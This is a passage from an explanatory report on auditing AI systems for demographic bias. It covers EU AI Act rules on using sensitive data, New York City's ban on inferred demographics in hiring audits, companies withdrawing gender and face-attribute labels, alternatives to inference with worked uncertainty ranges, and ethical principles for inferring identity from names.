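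Systems that the ban does not cover may still count as high-risk, and must then meet duties such as testing and documentation. Annex III of the Act includes biometric categorisation by inferred "sensitive or protected attributes". Recital 16 mentions sex and age as examples of biometric categories, but another recital links the high-risk rule to the list of sensitive data in data protection law, which contains neither, so it is unclear whether a tool that infers only gender or age is high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

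#### Sensitive data for finding bias

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, expanded who may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Since 27 July 2026, the permission has also covered organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could cut some groups off from public services.

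The permission applies only in exceptional cases. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data it uses, limit reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. These limits are close to what the EU's data protection bodies requested in January 2026, when they recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

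The new permission doesn't require the newly included organisations to look for bias, but Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text of the article with the changes marked.

Some safeguards make independent audits harder. A company that can't pass on the data may have to run the analysis itself and give an outside auditor only the results. Once it deletes the data, nobody can check for labelling mistakes. An identifiable person's inferred ethnicity is generally sensitive data too, so companies can't avoid the rules by inferring ethnicity instead of asking for it.

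### New York City's rule against inferred data

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The city's 2023 guidance doesn't allow auditors to use inferred demographic data for this. If an employer has too little data from real applicants, the auditor can use test data instead. The published results must also include the number of people left out of the calculations because their category was unknown.

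The rule prevents mislabelling that distorts comparisons, but it doesn't solve missing answers. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 don't state their race. The audit might show equal selection rates among the other 600, even if the tool rejected most of the Black applicants who left the question blank. If the audit reports the 400 missing answers, readers can at least see that this could have happened.

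### Companies that withdrew their labels

In 2020, Google removed gendered image labels on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal gender. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software the same year. In a letter to Congress, its chief executive objected to the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire features that predicted gender, age, emotion and several other traits from faces. It warned that misusing such predictions could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft kept them for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

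Google's reason doesn't apply to age, because a person has an actual age even when a photograph doesn't show it clearly. Microsoft's concern about misuse would apply even to a perfect classifier. These decisions mostly leave the choice to auditors, who can still use FairFace, DeepFace or a vision-language model.

### Alternatives to inference

The table compares four alternatives, using costs from studies described earlier where they are available.

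| Alternative | Example of cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Unpaid email survey, with reminders | People who don't answer |
| Consented dataset | About $74 per image | Participants differ from the people in the audited data |
| Five human raters | About 6 cents per image for gender | Raters share biases and can't see identity |
| Reporting a range | Little beyond the original audit | The range may leave out a source of error or be too wide to use |

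Asking people gives the best record of identity, but only for those who answer. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey of scholars, 14% of those contacted took part. If half the participants in such a survey were women, women could make up between 7% and 93% of everyone contacted, without some assumption about those who didn't answer. If 80% answered and 45% of them were women, the range would be 36% to 56%. Bogen recommends involving affected communities in planning the data collection and being open about how the organisation will handle the data, which may also persuade more people to answer.

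Datasets collected with consent are most useful for testing systems. Meta released the first version of Casual Conversations in 2021, with about 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants who had stated their own age and gender. A second version followed in 2023, with participants from seven countries. An auditor can use these videos to check whether a face detector fails more often for older women, without inferring anyone's age or gender, but not to estimate how many older women appear in LAION-400M. Annotators supplied the skin tone labels in Casual Conversations, so these may contain the perception biases described earlier.

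An auditor who keeps human raters' disagreements can show how uncertain a perceived label is, although raters can't report the identity of the person pictured. Suppose five raters label 500 randomly chosen photographs. All five choose "woman" for 160 and "man" for 290, and they disagree about the other 50. Instead of taking a majority vote, the auditor could report that between 32% and 42% of the people look like women, depending on how one counts the unclear cases, with a sampling error of about 4 points at either end.

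An auditor can also report a range that accounts for the classifier's errors. Suppose a tool labels 30% of the people "woman", and tests on similar photographs suggest that it correctly labels 75% to 85% of women and mislabels 3% to 7% of men as women. Correcting the count for each combination of these rates puts the true share of women between 29.5% and 37.5%. The auditor can then conclude that women are a minority in the dataset, but not whether they make up at least a third of it.

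Auditors can answer some questions without labelling real people. Bogen suggests testing a résumé scanner with fictional names common in different communities. Auditors can also compare results between postcodes with different racial make-ups, as long as they draw conclusions about the places, not about any particular person's race.

### Published principles and where they conflict with audits

In *What’s in a Name?*, a summary of their survey, Lockhart and colleagues point to five principles for inferring demographics from names. Their full paper sets them out:

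1. Be willing to refuse, because some tools should not exist and some studies should not use them.
2. Use inferred labels to study how others see people, not how people identify.
3. Adapt the method to the population, using expert knowledge of its names. In one Indonesian regency, for example, the choice between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names is a strong signal of how religious a family is.
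4. Study only groups that the tool can label accurately.
5. Use the labels only for totals, and check their accuracy and bias on the population in question.

The fourth principle is the hardest to reconcile with an audit. An auditor who followed it would leave Black Americans out of many studies of names, although they may be the group most at risk of discrimination. Openly restricting a study to certain groups is still better than using a confidence cut-off. With a cut-off, the results still appear to cover everyone, but the people removed are mostly from certain regions, especially Asian countries, as *Performance of name-to-gender inference* confirms.

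The fifth principle suits an audit that counts people but not one that compares outcomes. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using inferred gender as a variable in a statistical model, because the errors are related to race, disability and other traits. But an audit of hiring or lending has to link group to outcome. BIRDiE can do this for race, but only under assumptions that many audits can't meet.

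Gautam and colleagues are stricter. They consider it unacceptable to infer people's identity from their names, and they reject findings about real people that rest on names alone, even in aggregate. They say researchers should first ask whether they are studying names or people, then consider the cultural context, the possible harms and who gains power from the work, and finally ask whether the study is still worth doing. They do accept research on how people perceive names or how language models respond to them.

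Audits cannot rely on self-identification when nobody can ask the people being studied. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, agree that self-identification is more accurate and more ethical, but call automated inference unavoidable for large studies of historical publications. That overstates the case, since researchers can choose not to do such a study, although some inequalities in the historical record would then remain unmeasured.

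An auditor can avoid part of the conflict by making a narrower claim. An audit of photographs can report how many people look like women to observers, which fits the second principle. A study of old journals can report how many authors had names that parents usually gave to girls. But many readers will take either figure as the number of women, so the auditor has to explain the difference wherever the figure appears, including in the headline.
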